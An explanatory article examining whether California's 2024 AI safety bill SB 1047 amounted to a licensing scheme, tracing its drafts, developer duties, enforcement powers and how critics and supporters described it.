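# Did California's SB 1047 require a government licence to train AI?

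## The bill, the claim, and what counts as a licence

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The bill's formal name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wanted to reduce the risk that a future model would cause or enable a catastrophe, which the bill called a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and it never became law.

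Some opponents of SB 1047 described it as a licensing or pre-approval scheme, under which a developer would need the state's permission before training or releasing a model. Anyone can check that claim against the bill's text once they define "licence" and know which version of the bill the speaker meant.

### Coverage and passage

The bill's main duties fell on developers of "covered models", which in the final text mainly meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. An operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as an addition, and the threshold counts all the operations in a training run. Ten thousand processors, each performing a million billion operations a second, would together need about four months to reach it. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, compared the count to the steel or electricity used to make a car,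 which reveals little about what the car can do. Midha is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took around 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold, according to an estimate cited by the law professor Jess Miers, another opponent of the bill, in Techdirt's *SB 1047*. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (Mowshowitz, 2024), which is broadly sympathetic to the bill, placed the threshold above the estimated computation used to train GPT-4.

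Wiener's first draft had no cost condition, and it also covered models that matched the performance of a 10^26-operation model with less computation. The $100 million condition came later. *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) explains that computing power gets cheaper over time, so a threshold based only on operations would eventually have covered smaller companies. The final bill also covered developers who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model (training it further with additional data).

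Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. Wiener amended the bill heavily in August in response to criticism from industry. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August. Because the text had changed, the Senate had to vote again, and it approved the bill by 30 to 9 the next day. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that went to the governor, gives the dates of both August votes.

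Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He said he supported the bill's safety objectives, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

### What makes a rule a licence

A licence is permission that an official body can grant or refuse, and that a person must have before lawfully starting an activity. In California, for example, someone who wants to cut hair for a living must apply to a state board and take its examination. The board can refuse the application, and cutting hair for pay is illegal until the board approves it, even if the board causes the delay.

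The same hairdresser is also subject to three kinds of rule that are not licences. One is a duty to file papers, such as a tax return, which the state may dispute later while the salon stays open. Another is a duty of care, which requires the hairdresser to take reasonable care with bleach and scissors but doesn't require an official to approve each appointment. The third is liability after harm, under which a court can order the hairdresser to pay a customer whose scalp is burned. Any of these may be expensive, and liability may be ruinous, but none of them gives an official the power to refuse permission in advance.

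Four questions separate a licence from its neighbours:

1. Must the developer apply to anyone?
2. Can an official refuse?
3. Is it unlawful to begin before an answer arrives?
4. What happens if the official stays silent?

Under a licence, the first three answers are yes, and an applicant who gets no reply must keep waiting. The effect of silence is the most useful test in doubtful cases, because a document due before an activity starts can otherwise look exactly like an application. If the developer may send the document and start work without waiting for a reply, the rule is a filing duty. Some schemes fall in between, requiring the applicant to wait a set number of days, after which silence counts as consent. These are still a form of pre-approval, since an official can refuse during the waiting period.

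A duty that must be met before an activity starts is not necessarily a licence requirement. A hairdresser must clean the scissors before the first customer sits down, but that rule doesn't require anyone's permission. SB 1047 contained several duties that a developer had to meet before training or before release, and a reader who takes "before" to mean "with permission" will see a licence in any of them.

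A looser charge is that rules can amount to a licence in practice if a developer cannot proceed without an official's consent, even when the text never mentions a licence. That is a claim about effects, so quoting the statute is not enough to prove or refute it.

### What opponents wrote

The words "licence", "permission" and "pre-approval" are hard to find in what the bill's critics published. The closest wording is in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional the week the bill was introduced. In it, policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that certain models "must go through a regulatory process before training begins" and would exist "under the thumb of the State of California". He was describing models whose developers had not made what the February draft called a "positive safety determination", a declaration that a model was free of hazardous capabilities.

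The regulatory process that Ball quoted from the draft required the developer to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, follow published guidance, review the safety plan every year, and send changes to the plan to a new state office. The developer also could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Ball wrote that after all this a developer could either "self-certify" or train under further restrictions. No official in that account has the power to refuse, although the phrase about a regulatory process, taken alone, suggests an application and a decision. Ball's complaint about delay and burden deserves an answer, but it does not describe a licence.

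The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, came close to the licensing claim by another route. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* says the bill introduces "a form of unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", meaning computer code. In American constitutional law, a prior restraint is a government act that blocks expression before it happens, and the textbook case is requiring a licence to print. The phrase therefore implies pre-approval, but the group did not identify any official who would grant or withhold it. Its more concrete complaint was that developers would have to certify a model's safety before they had begun to test it. The same page quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who warned that open-source developers would "cast themselves on the mercy of regulators". He was worried that regulators would decide which harms were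 unreasonable, which is a concern about liability for conduct and its results.

Other critics often made weaker claims, many of which used the verb "certify". In the introduction to Midha's interview, dated 19 June 2024, a16z wrote that before training began, developers "would need to certify" that their models would not provide hazardous capabilities. In April, Ball had used "guarantee" for the same duty in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). Center for American Entrepreneurship's *California AI Bill is Wrongheaded and Threatens American Innovation* objected that developers would have to "certify the safety of model applications" outside their responsibility. In September, Miers wrote in Techdirt of "strict pre-training and pre-release requirements" and said that developers could not release a model unless they could certify that it posed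 no unreasonable risk. Miers was still describing the "positive safety determination", which the final text no longer contained.

In all four statements, the developer does the certifying. The term can be confusing because in other industries an authority certifies, as when a regulator certifies an aircraft maker's design. Under SB 1047, the developer signed its own declaration. That could be onerous, and in the earlier drafts a knowingly false declaration would have been perjury, but it was a filing rather than a licence.

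Other objections concerned the power of a new state body. On 5 April 2024 CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to a regulator with "an ambiguous and ambitious purview". Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, complained in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* of a five-person board with "the power to dictate standards to developers". Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". None of the three alleged that the body could clear or block one company's training run. The power to set standards for a whole industry is different, though it can be broad and open to abuse.

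Some critics predicted that fear of the courts would stop development altogether. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) argued on 29 April that liability for general-purpose tools would in practice allow only big businesses with well-funded legal teams to create them. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, called the shutdown requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", as GZERO Media (2024) reported. Even Brian Chau, one of the bill's fiercest opponents, wrote in August that the main problem was "fining and punishing AI research" (*The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, From the New World). Fines and lawsuits come after the act, so an argument based on them presupposes that the developer was free to begin, though it can still be a strong argument against a bill and can support the charge that the bill required a licence in practice.

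### How common the claim was

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published its list of misrepresentations on 27 September 2024, two days before the veto, when nearly the whole debate lay in view. It picked out four of the most significant:

- **The safety standard.** Critics claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could cause catastrophe. The text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty.
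- **Perjury.** Critics claimed that an honest mistake in the paperwork could send a developer to jail. Perjury in California requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false.
- **The "kill switch".** Critics claimed that developers would need the ability to shut down copies of open models that others had already downloaded. Brookings found this case ambiguous, because one clause of the June text did lend itself to that reading.
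- **Scope.** Critics claimed that the bill bound startups, small businesses and academics. Brookings thought this potentially the most widespread error of all.

Licensing is not on the Brookings list. The nearest item is the safety standard, which may have contributed to the belief that the bill required a licence, since a duty to prove something suggests that someone must accept or reject the proof. But Brookings treated this item as a misunderstanding of how much confidence the law demanded, and did not mention any supposed approval step.

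*Lies and deception*, Lovely's attack on a16z's campaign, also doesn't list a licence requirement among the false claims about the bill. It focuses on two claims, that developers must prove their models could never do harm and that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. The lesser untruths it lists involve Y Combinator, the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress. A licence requirement was also absent from the seven headline objections that a16z sent to Wiener on 2 August, and from the text of the open letter *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which has 228 signatories. One signatory, Danielle Fong, added a personal note against "third party model certification", but that is a complaint about outside auditors, not state permission.

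So the literal claim was rare in print, much rarer than the claims about certification, jail and open source, but it did circulate. On 18 June 2024 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote, "to set the record straight", that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". Staff seldom deny a claim that nobody has made, so the denial is evidence that people were making it, even though the committee favoured the bill and its analysis is partisan on the merits.

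While gathering objections to the bill from Twitter and elsewhere in the spring, Mowshowitz found that people believed a developer needed a "limited duty exemption" to train any model at all. The exemption was optional, and developers could claim it for themselves. Mowshowitz also addressed whether a government agency would have to approve AI systems before release, and answered that other proposals had included this step but SB 1047 did not. This suggests that the claim appeared mostly in social media posts and conversation, and that some people may have carried it over from a different bill.

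Some supporters used comparisons that could suggest licensing. Max Tegmark, a physicist who backed the bill, likened its approach to the rule that drug companies must run clinical trials before selling a medicine, but new medicines also need a regulator's approval. Other supporters, in a letter quoted by GZERO Media, protested that dangerous AI systems faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". They were referring to the number of rules, but hairdressers in California also need a licence to work.

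## What a developer would have had to do under the final bill

The bill that the California Legislature sent to the governor lists nearly all of a developer's duties in section 22603, roughly in the order they would arise. Section 22602 defines terms, section 22604 sets rules for cloud providers, and section 22606 covers penalties and court orders. Section 11547.6 would have created the Board of Frontier Models.

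AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an unofficial plain-text copy of the bill, uses the words "approved" and "licensing" once each in its operative sections. "Approved" appears in a rule that the Board must approve regulations and guidance, and "licensing" appears in a passage about contracts for a proposed public computing cluster. Neither concerns a developer's model. A bill can require permission without using either word, so each duty still needs checking.

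### Before training

Under section 22603(a), a developer must meet several requirements before it starts to train a covered model. It must take reasonable cybersecurity measures against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It must be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model that it controls. It must write and implement a safety and security protocol.

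The protocol has to describe protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care, and a procedure for testing whether the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It must explain how the tests allow for later modifications to the model, when the developer would shut the model down, and how the developer may change the protocol itself. An outsider should be able to tell from the document whether the developer has followed it. The developer chooses the methods. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, by supporters of the bill, points out that the bill does not prescribe a particular way to achieve adequate cybersecurity or carry out a shutdown.

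The developer would then have had to publish the protocol and send a copy to California's Attorney General. It could have redacted only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the Attorney General could have asked to see the full version.

A developer sending the protocol would not have been applying for permission to train, although the protocol was the only document it would have had to send to a state official before training. The bill set no waiting period, and no clause allowed the Attorney General to reject the protocol or delay training while reading it. A developer that had met its other duties could have started training as soon as it sent the protocol, and the training would have been lawful even if the Attorney General never read it.

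Starting to train without a safety protocol would have been unlawful, so the bill did restrict training. But a developer could have met this requirement by putting a protocol in place, without waiting for an official's approval.

### "Required in order to train"

Under the definition in section 22602(o), a safety and security protocol must specify that compliance with the protocol is "required in order to train" the developer's model, and also to run it, keep it or let outsiders use it. The words "required in order to train" are especially easy to misread as a permit requirement.

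The phrase describes what the company's own document must contain. The developer has to adopt an internal rule that its staff may train or run the model only in accordance with the protocol. Similarly, if the state required every salon to have a staff handbook that bans using bleach without a patch test, the owner would still write and apply the rule.

A developer that broke its own internal rule would have violated state law, because section 22603(a)(4) required it to implement its protocol as written. But the developer could have amended the protocol by following the procedure it had set out. It would then have had to publish the new version and send it to the Attorney General within 30 days of a material change, but the Attorney General could not have vetoed the change.

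### Renting the computers

A developer that rented computing power from a cloud provider would also have had to answer the provider's questions. Under section 22604, when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The provider would also have had to repeat the checks before each use by a returning customer, keep records for seven years, and show appropriate records to the Attorney General on request.

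These checks resemble the ones a bank makes when someone opens an account. The provider is a private company, and the bill doesn't require it to ask the state about a customer or to turn away a customer who lacks a protocol. It must be able to shut down the computers a customer is using, but the bill doesn't specify when it must do so. A provider that broke these rules would face penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

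The rule also misses some clusters that could train a covered model, because it applies only to those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. The ten thousand processors in the earlier example would reach only a tenth of that, but they could train a covered model in about four months.

### Before use or release

The developer would have had to meet the next set of duties, in section 22603(b), before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company would therefore have had to meet them before its engineers used an unreleased model to write ordinary product code.

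The developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure, as far as it reasonably could, that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. It would not have had to send the test results to an official before release.

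Section 22603(c) would then have forbidden the developer to use or release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban would not have applied to a model capable of such harm if safeguards had reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

The ban is the closest thing in the final bill to refusing a licence, but the developer would have applied it to itself. If the developer decided that the remaining risk was not unreasonable, it could have released the model the same day. A court might later have disagreed. In judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. One disadvantage for developers is that if something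 went wrong, they could have pointed only to their own records, whereas a licensed business can also point to its licence.

*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an independent summary written for the Carnegie Endowment while the bill awaited the governor's decision, lists the same assessment and safeguards among the developer's duties. It does not list an approval step either.

### After release

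The developer would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days after first releasing the model or putting it to ordinary use. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign it. The statement had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, the risk that the protocol would not prevent them, and how the signatory checked that the company had complied. The developer would have had to submit a new statement every year while the model remained in commercial or public use. Since the first statement could arrive a month after release, it could not have been a request for permission to release.

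A developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) is one example. The 72 hours would have started when the developer learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe that it had happened. The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations or dangerous models, so the Attorney General would not have depended entirely on what companies chose to disclose.

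From 1 January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have checked the developer's compliance with section 22603, listed any failures and recommended improvements. The developer would then have had to publish the report, with any permitted redactions, and send a copy to the Attorney General.

A damning audit report could embarrass the company and give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit, but it would not take the model off the market. No clause in the final bill makes release depend on passing an audit, or even on completing one. An earlier draft included such a condition from 2028, but the 3 July draft, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), shows it struck out.

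### What the Board of Frontier Models could approve

The governor would have appointed five of the Board's nine members, from the open-source community, the AI industry, and specialists in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the remaining two members.

The Board's power of approval covered three kinds of document, all drafted by the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body:

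- **Size thresholds.** By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the agency would issue regulations updating the amount of computation that makes a model a covered model. It could not change the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation.
- **Rules for audits.** On the same timetable, the agency would issue binding requirements for how auditors do their work. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, notes that earlier drafts had provided only for optional guidance. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.
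- **Safety guidance.** The agency would publish advice on preventing unreasonable risks. The supporters' summary describes this guidance as voluntary, which is slightly generous, because section 22603(i) requires developers to consider it. They would not have to follow it.

The Board could therefore have influenced which models the law covered and how auditors inspected their developers. It would have had no power to examine a particular model, and developers would not have had to submit anything to it. Its powers over regulations and guidance are set out in subdivisions (d) to (g) of section 11547.6. Another clause bars members from having a financial interest in any entity "subject to regulation by the board", but this is a conflict-of-interest rule and does not give the Board further powers.

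### A worked case

Suppose Governor Newsom had signed the bill, and a developer began training a model on 2 March 2026 and released it on 1 September. Training takes 2×10^26 operations and costs $150 million at market prices for cloud computing, which the bill uses to measure cost. Both figures exceed the bill's thresholds, so the model is a covered model.

| Deadline | What the developer must do | Section | Who receives it |
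|---|---|---|---|
| Before training starts on 2 March 2026 | Have cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a protocol in place; publish the redacted protocol | 22603(a) | The public and the Attorney General |
| Before release on 1 September 2026 | Assess the model, record the tests, add safeguards and make the model's actions traceable | 22603(b) | Nobody; the developer keeps the test records |
| 1 October 2026 | Submit the first statement of compliance | 22603(h) | The Attorney General |
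| Yearly from 2026 | Hire an auditor and publish the redacted report | 22603(e) | The public and the Attorney General |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report the incident | 22603(g) | The Attorney General |

If the Attorney General replied to none of these documents, the developer could still release the model on 1 September. The dates would change if its staff began using the model for everyday work on 1 July. The assessment and safeguards would then have to be in place before that day, and the statement would be due by 31 July. (The law that actually applied in September 2026 was SB 53, a later bill by Wiener, which requires developers to publish a transparency report at or before deployment, according to the National Law Review.)

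If the developer violated the bill by neglecting its safeguards, and this led to property damage, the Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the computing cost, in this case $15 million. For a later violation, the limit would be 30 percent, or $45 million. These penalties would apply to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The damage would not have to reach the $500 million in the definition of critical harm. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which have no such limit, as well as punitive damages and legal fees.

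If the developer's only fault was sending its statement two weeks late, and nobody was harmed or in imminent danger, these percentage penalties would not apply. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to comply.

### Who could stop a model

Under the bill, the developer could stop its own model, but the Attorney General would have needed a court order to halt a training run or a release. Section 22606(a) would have required the Attorney General to bring a civil action "for a violation of this chapter", in which the court could grant an injunction.

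The final bill required harm or an imminent risk only for percentage penalties, under 22606(a)(1), and not for injunctions, under 22606(a)(4). If a developer had begun training without a protocol, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the run even though nobody had been hurt. The June version limited injunctions, too, to cases of harm or imminent risk, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis.

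Calvin nevertheless said that an injunction would be hard to get, because California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That account omits a rule that favours the government. Bird (1983) set out the rule for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, in which a county accused a waste company of breaking the terms of its zoning permit. The rule applies to preliminary injunctions, which last until trial. When a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the judge must weigh the actual harm to each side.

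SB 1047 specifically provided for injunctions, so the Attorney General could probably have relied on this presumption. A developer facing a delayed launch might have struggled to overcome it. The waste company stood to lose substantial revenue, but the court did not consider that grave enough. In a later opinion, California judges repeated a 2020 ruling from a case against Uber that a party suffers no grave or irreparable harm from an order not to break the law.

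Even so, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the developer had probably violated the bill, and the developer could have carried on until the judge ruled. By contrast, the waste company began its project by applying to the county for a permit in July 1979. The planning commission approved the application in August 1980 after a public hearing, and the site opened that December. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General a power to go to court like the county's, but no power to withhold a permit.

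## Why earlier drafts could be mistaken for a licence

Much of the criticism of SB 1047 dates from before August 2024, when the bill looked more like a licensing scheme than its final version did. The drafts of 16 April and 5 June would have created a state office for AI models and let a developer avoid most of the safety duties by sending that office a signed declaration.

### How the exemption worked

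Under the California Legislature's draft of 16 April, a developer planning a covered model could either declare the model free of hazardous capabilities and claim a "limited duty exemption", or take on the full safety duties. The draft defined a hazardous capability as the ability to help someone cause one of the bill's critical harms in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model.

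To claim the exemption, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or came close to having, such a capability. It had to leave a safety margin and allow for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning. The 5 June draft replaced this test with "reasonable assurance".

Under an easier test, a developer could claim the exemption if it expected its model to score lower than an existing model on all the relevant benchmarks and to be no more capable in general. The existing model had to be either exempt itself, or outside the bill's scope and plainly harmless. Once one company had properly exempted a large model, a second company planning a slightly weaker one could use the exempt model as its comparison.

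A developer that decided before training that its model qualified for the exemption had to send a certification, made under penalty of perjury and giving its reasons, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. A developer that did not claim the exemption had to take much the same precautions before training as under the final bill, and send the Division a copy of its safety and security protocol.

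After training, a developer without an exemption had to test the model and could then claim the exemption. It could file the certification for that exemption up to 30 days after releasing the model. If the model still did not qualify, the developer had to add safeguards before release and certify its compliance every year, again under penalty of perjury.

The developer didn't have to wait for a reply under either route. The drafts didn't require the Division to answer a certification, and they gave it no power to reject one.

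A developer that mistakenly claimed the exemption in good faith did not break the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the full duties. This protection did not cover unreasonable claims. A claim was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk, and a risk was foreseeable if the Division, among others, had identified it before the model's release. By identifying a risk, the Division could therefore have weakened a developer's position in court, but it could not have cancelled the exemption.

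### From "shall" to "may"

The California Legislature's draft of 8 April said that before training a developer "shall determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". Amendments on 16 April renamed this a limited duty exemption and said that a developer "may determine" whether its model qualified. They also allowed, rather than required, the Attorney General to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law.

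A coalition of industry groups had read the old wording as a ban. They argued that developers had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had made a positive safety determination, which put them in "a perpetual catch-22". California Senate Judiciary Committee staff responded in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April. They replied that developers only had to decide "whether" they could make that determination, and could answer no, adopt the safeguards and start training. The staff expected most developers to answer no, given how powerful the models were likely to be.

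The staff were right about the text, and the April change removed even the duty to ask. But the new name, "exemption," created a different problem because it sounds like something an office grants to people who apply for it. The old name, "positive safety determination," had sounded like an inspector's verdict.

### The features that looked like a licence

The Division would have looked much like a licensing office. It would have received certifications, published summaries of the annual ones and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It could also have charged fees, including one for submitting a certification, up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Licence applicants likewise send a form and a fee to a state office before starting work.

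Even MultiState, a company that tracks legislation, used language that suggests state approval. Its *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* described the original bill as "a regulatory regime to certify models".

The table applies the four questions from the first section to the features that invited the misreading.

| Feature of the April and June drafts | Must the developer apply? | Can an official refuse? | Is it unlawful to begin before an answer? | What if the office stays silent? |
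|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | No | No | No | Work continues |
| Fee for a certification | No; the fee accompanies a filing | No | No | Work continues |
| Certification or protocol sent before training | No; the developer files a document | No | No | The developer may train |
| Mandatory "covered guidance" | No | No, but the Division could tighten the rules for everyone | No | Existing guidance still applies |
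| Duty to refrain from training | No | No; the developer judges the risk | No, since it asks nobody | The developer must still judge the risk |

None of the features is a licence, but the last two deserve a closer look because they could have stopped a developer from training.

A developer without an exemption had to "implement all covered guidance", which meant guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as well as industry best practices. The protocol also had to meet any other criteria in the Division's guidance. The Division could therefore have added to developers' duties without a new vote in the legislature. If it had required a test that no model could pass, it would have blocked every developer without an exemption, though it still would not have decided on individual models.

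Critics had good reason to worry about this power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, who otherwise defended the bill's approach, called the language on guidance "arguably overly vague". The April amendments narrowed the definition by dropping standards recognised by academics and nonprofits, but developers still had to implement the guidance.

Under section 22603(b)(9) of both the April and June drafts, a developer without an exemption had to refrain from starting training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. To comply, a developer might have had to abandon a project. It would also have had to judge the risk before there was a model to test.

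But the developer would have made that judgement itself. If the Attorney General disagreed, the next step was a lawsuit, and under these drafts a court could issue an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final bill dropped the ban on starting to train.

### Mowshowitz's reading of the bill

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, reviewed the bill clause by clause several times as it changed. His first review, soon after the bill's introduction, replied to Dean Ball's claim that it would strangle AI. Mowshowitz called the positive safety determination an "escape clause" from the other duties, and wrote that no one was telling developers they could not train. That was too strong, because the duty to refrain did forbid training in some circumstances. He worried that the bill had loopholes, such as a developer deliberately lowering its model's benchmark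 scores to qualify for the determination.

On 2 May 2024 he published a long question-and-answer post, after a wave of objections on social media. It sets out the bill as a flow chart, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If the model is below both the 10^26 threshold and the expected state of the art for 2024, the developer need do nothing.
2. If the model is derived from someone else's, the developer need do nothing, because the duties fall on the original developer.
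3. If the model will be weaker than one already outside the rules or exempt from them, the developer may certify this and take the exemption.
4. Otherwise the developer adopts the safety measures and trains the model.
5. After training, the developer tests the model and may claim the exemption if the results support it.
6. A developer without an exemption must add reasonable safeguards before release, or keep the model unreleased.

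The post then lists ten misconceptions. Two concern permission to train: that a developer needed the exemption for a model outside the bill's scope, and that it needed the exemption for a covered model. Others are that the bill would affect most AI developers, threaten academics, target open-source models and send people to jail for a mistake on a form. Mowshowitz answered "No. Never." to the question of whether anyone is ever forced to get the exemption, and blamed the belief that someone is on "a hallucination of how the bill works".

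His answer is correct for both drafts. The flow chart is a less reliable guide to whether a developer could always train, because its fourth step omits the duty to refrain. A developer that declined the exemption and adopted every safeguard would still have had to stop if it thought an unreasonable risk remained.

Mowshowitz also wrote a condensed version for the magazine Asterisk, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* It responds to a campaign by Brian Chau's advocacy group, Alliance for the Future, which had claimed that the Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers. Mowshowitz replied that the Division could not enforce rules, order arrests or block a model's release. Brookings later treated the group's claim as the most hyperbolic version of the perjury myth.

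Yet the article says developers "can apply for a limited duty exemption", which is how one would describe a licence. It also says the bill created no new regulatory agency, because the Division would sit inside an existing department. That is hard to accept, since the Division would have written guidance that some developers had to follow. A careful defender of the bill wrote "apply for", so a hurried reader might understandably have believed that someone had to approve the application.

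### What he conceded and what others disputed

The question-and-answer post identified two serious drafting flaws. The definition of a derivative model set no limit on additional training, so a company could have turned a modest open model into a powerful one and left the original developer responsible. The definition of a hazardous capability was too broad because it compared a criminal using the model with a criminal who had no covered model, even though safe covered models might already be in everyday use.

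The June draft addressed both problems. A model ceased to be derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original computation, and the comparison now assumed that criminals could use exempt models. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz welcomed these changes but regretted the new $100 million threshold. He thought the exemption had already protected developers of less advanced models, and complained that people had misrepresented the exemption "over and over".

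He also conceded that if models became more dangerous and nobody found a way to show that they were safe, the bill could impose a "de facto cap" on their capabilities, at some unknown level above GPT-4. He thought open models might face a lower cap, because their developers cannot control what others do with them. He added that anyone who wanted development to continue regardless should oppose the bill. Such a cap would have stopped developers as effectively as a refused licence, although no official would have imposed it.

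Jessica Taylor, one of the critics he quoted, thought the bill might have this effect immediately. She saw no way for a developer to give an honest assurance that its protocol would work, partly because users can get around a model's safeguards. Her objection applied to both routes into training, since the exemption and the protocol each depended on reasonable assurance. Mowshowitz replied that she was reading the law too literally. Auditors use the same standard, and he believed he could already give such an assurance for GPT-4 and its main competitors. His answer is fair for the models of 2024, but it doesn't settle what would have happened with more capable ones.

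Readers also challenged Mowshowitz on perjury. He had argued that prosecutions are very rare, and counted nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. One reader answered that governments use rarely enforced laws against people they dislike. The figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he breaks it down by federal court district. It therefore appears to count federal cases, whereas SB 1047 would have extended California's own perjury law. He made a better argument when he said that an honest mistake is not perjury.

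### What changed in August

In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed eliminating the exemption and placing the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models. Wiener's August amendments removed the Division altogether. He said the amendments addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", though not every request, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

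Mowshowitz reviewed the result in *Guide to SB 1047*, on his Substack, and credited the AI company Anthropic with many of the changes. Several of them answered criticisms that had fed the belief in a licence:

- **The new regulator.** Critics had warned that a new office would look for things to regulate. With the Division gone, most of its incoming reports went to the Attorney General, and the guide marks the objection as moot.
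- **Jail for paperwork.** The amendments removed the penalty of perjury. Calvin notes that the new statements of compliance would instead follow existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency.
- **Testing before training.** The bill now required specific tests before release rather than before training. This dealt with what remained of the catch-22 complaint.
- **Proof of safety.** "Reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, replaced "reasonable assurance", which critics had taken to mean proof.
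- **Shutdown and deletion.** The text no longer named the shutdown or deletion of a model among the orders a court could make.

The amendments did less to satisfy critics of an unelected board, since they enlarged the planned Board from five members to nine. But developers no longer had to follow the state's safety guidance, which largely answered the complaint that officials could dictate standards to them.

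Critics also continued to object that "reasonable care" was too vague for a developer to know in advance whether it had done enough. Mowshowitz replied in the guide that a developer who wanted the government to confirm this was asking for "prior restraint" and a government evaluation. On this view, developers had to accept some uncertainty if they did not want a licensing system.

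## Wiener's denials and the argument that it was a licence in practice

Between May and August 2024, Wiener said at least five times that SB 1047 required no licence, in statements to critics, reporters and a member of Congress. The bill kept changing during those months, so each denial needs checking against the version current when he made it.

### The denials from May to August

Wiener gave his fullest denial in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published on 20 May, the day before the Senate vote. He wrote that the bill "doesn't require licensing or permission to train or deploy any models", and added that he had rejected a proposal to make developers obtain a state licence before releasing a frontier model.

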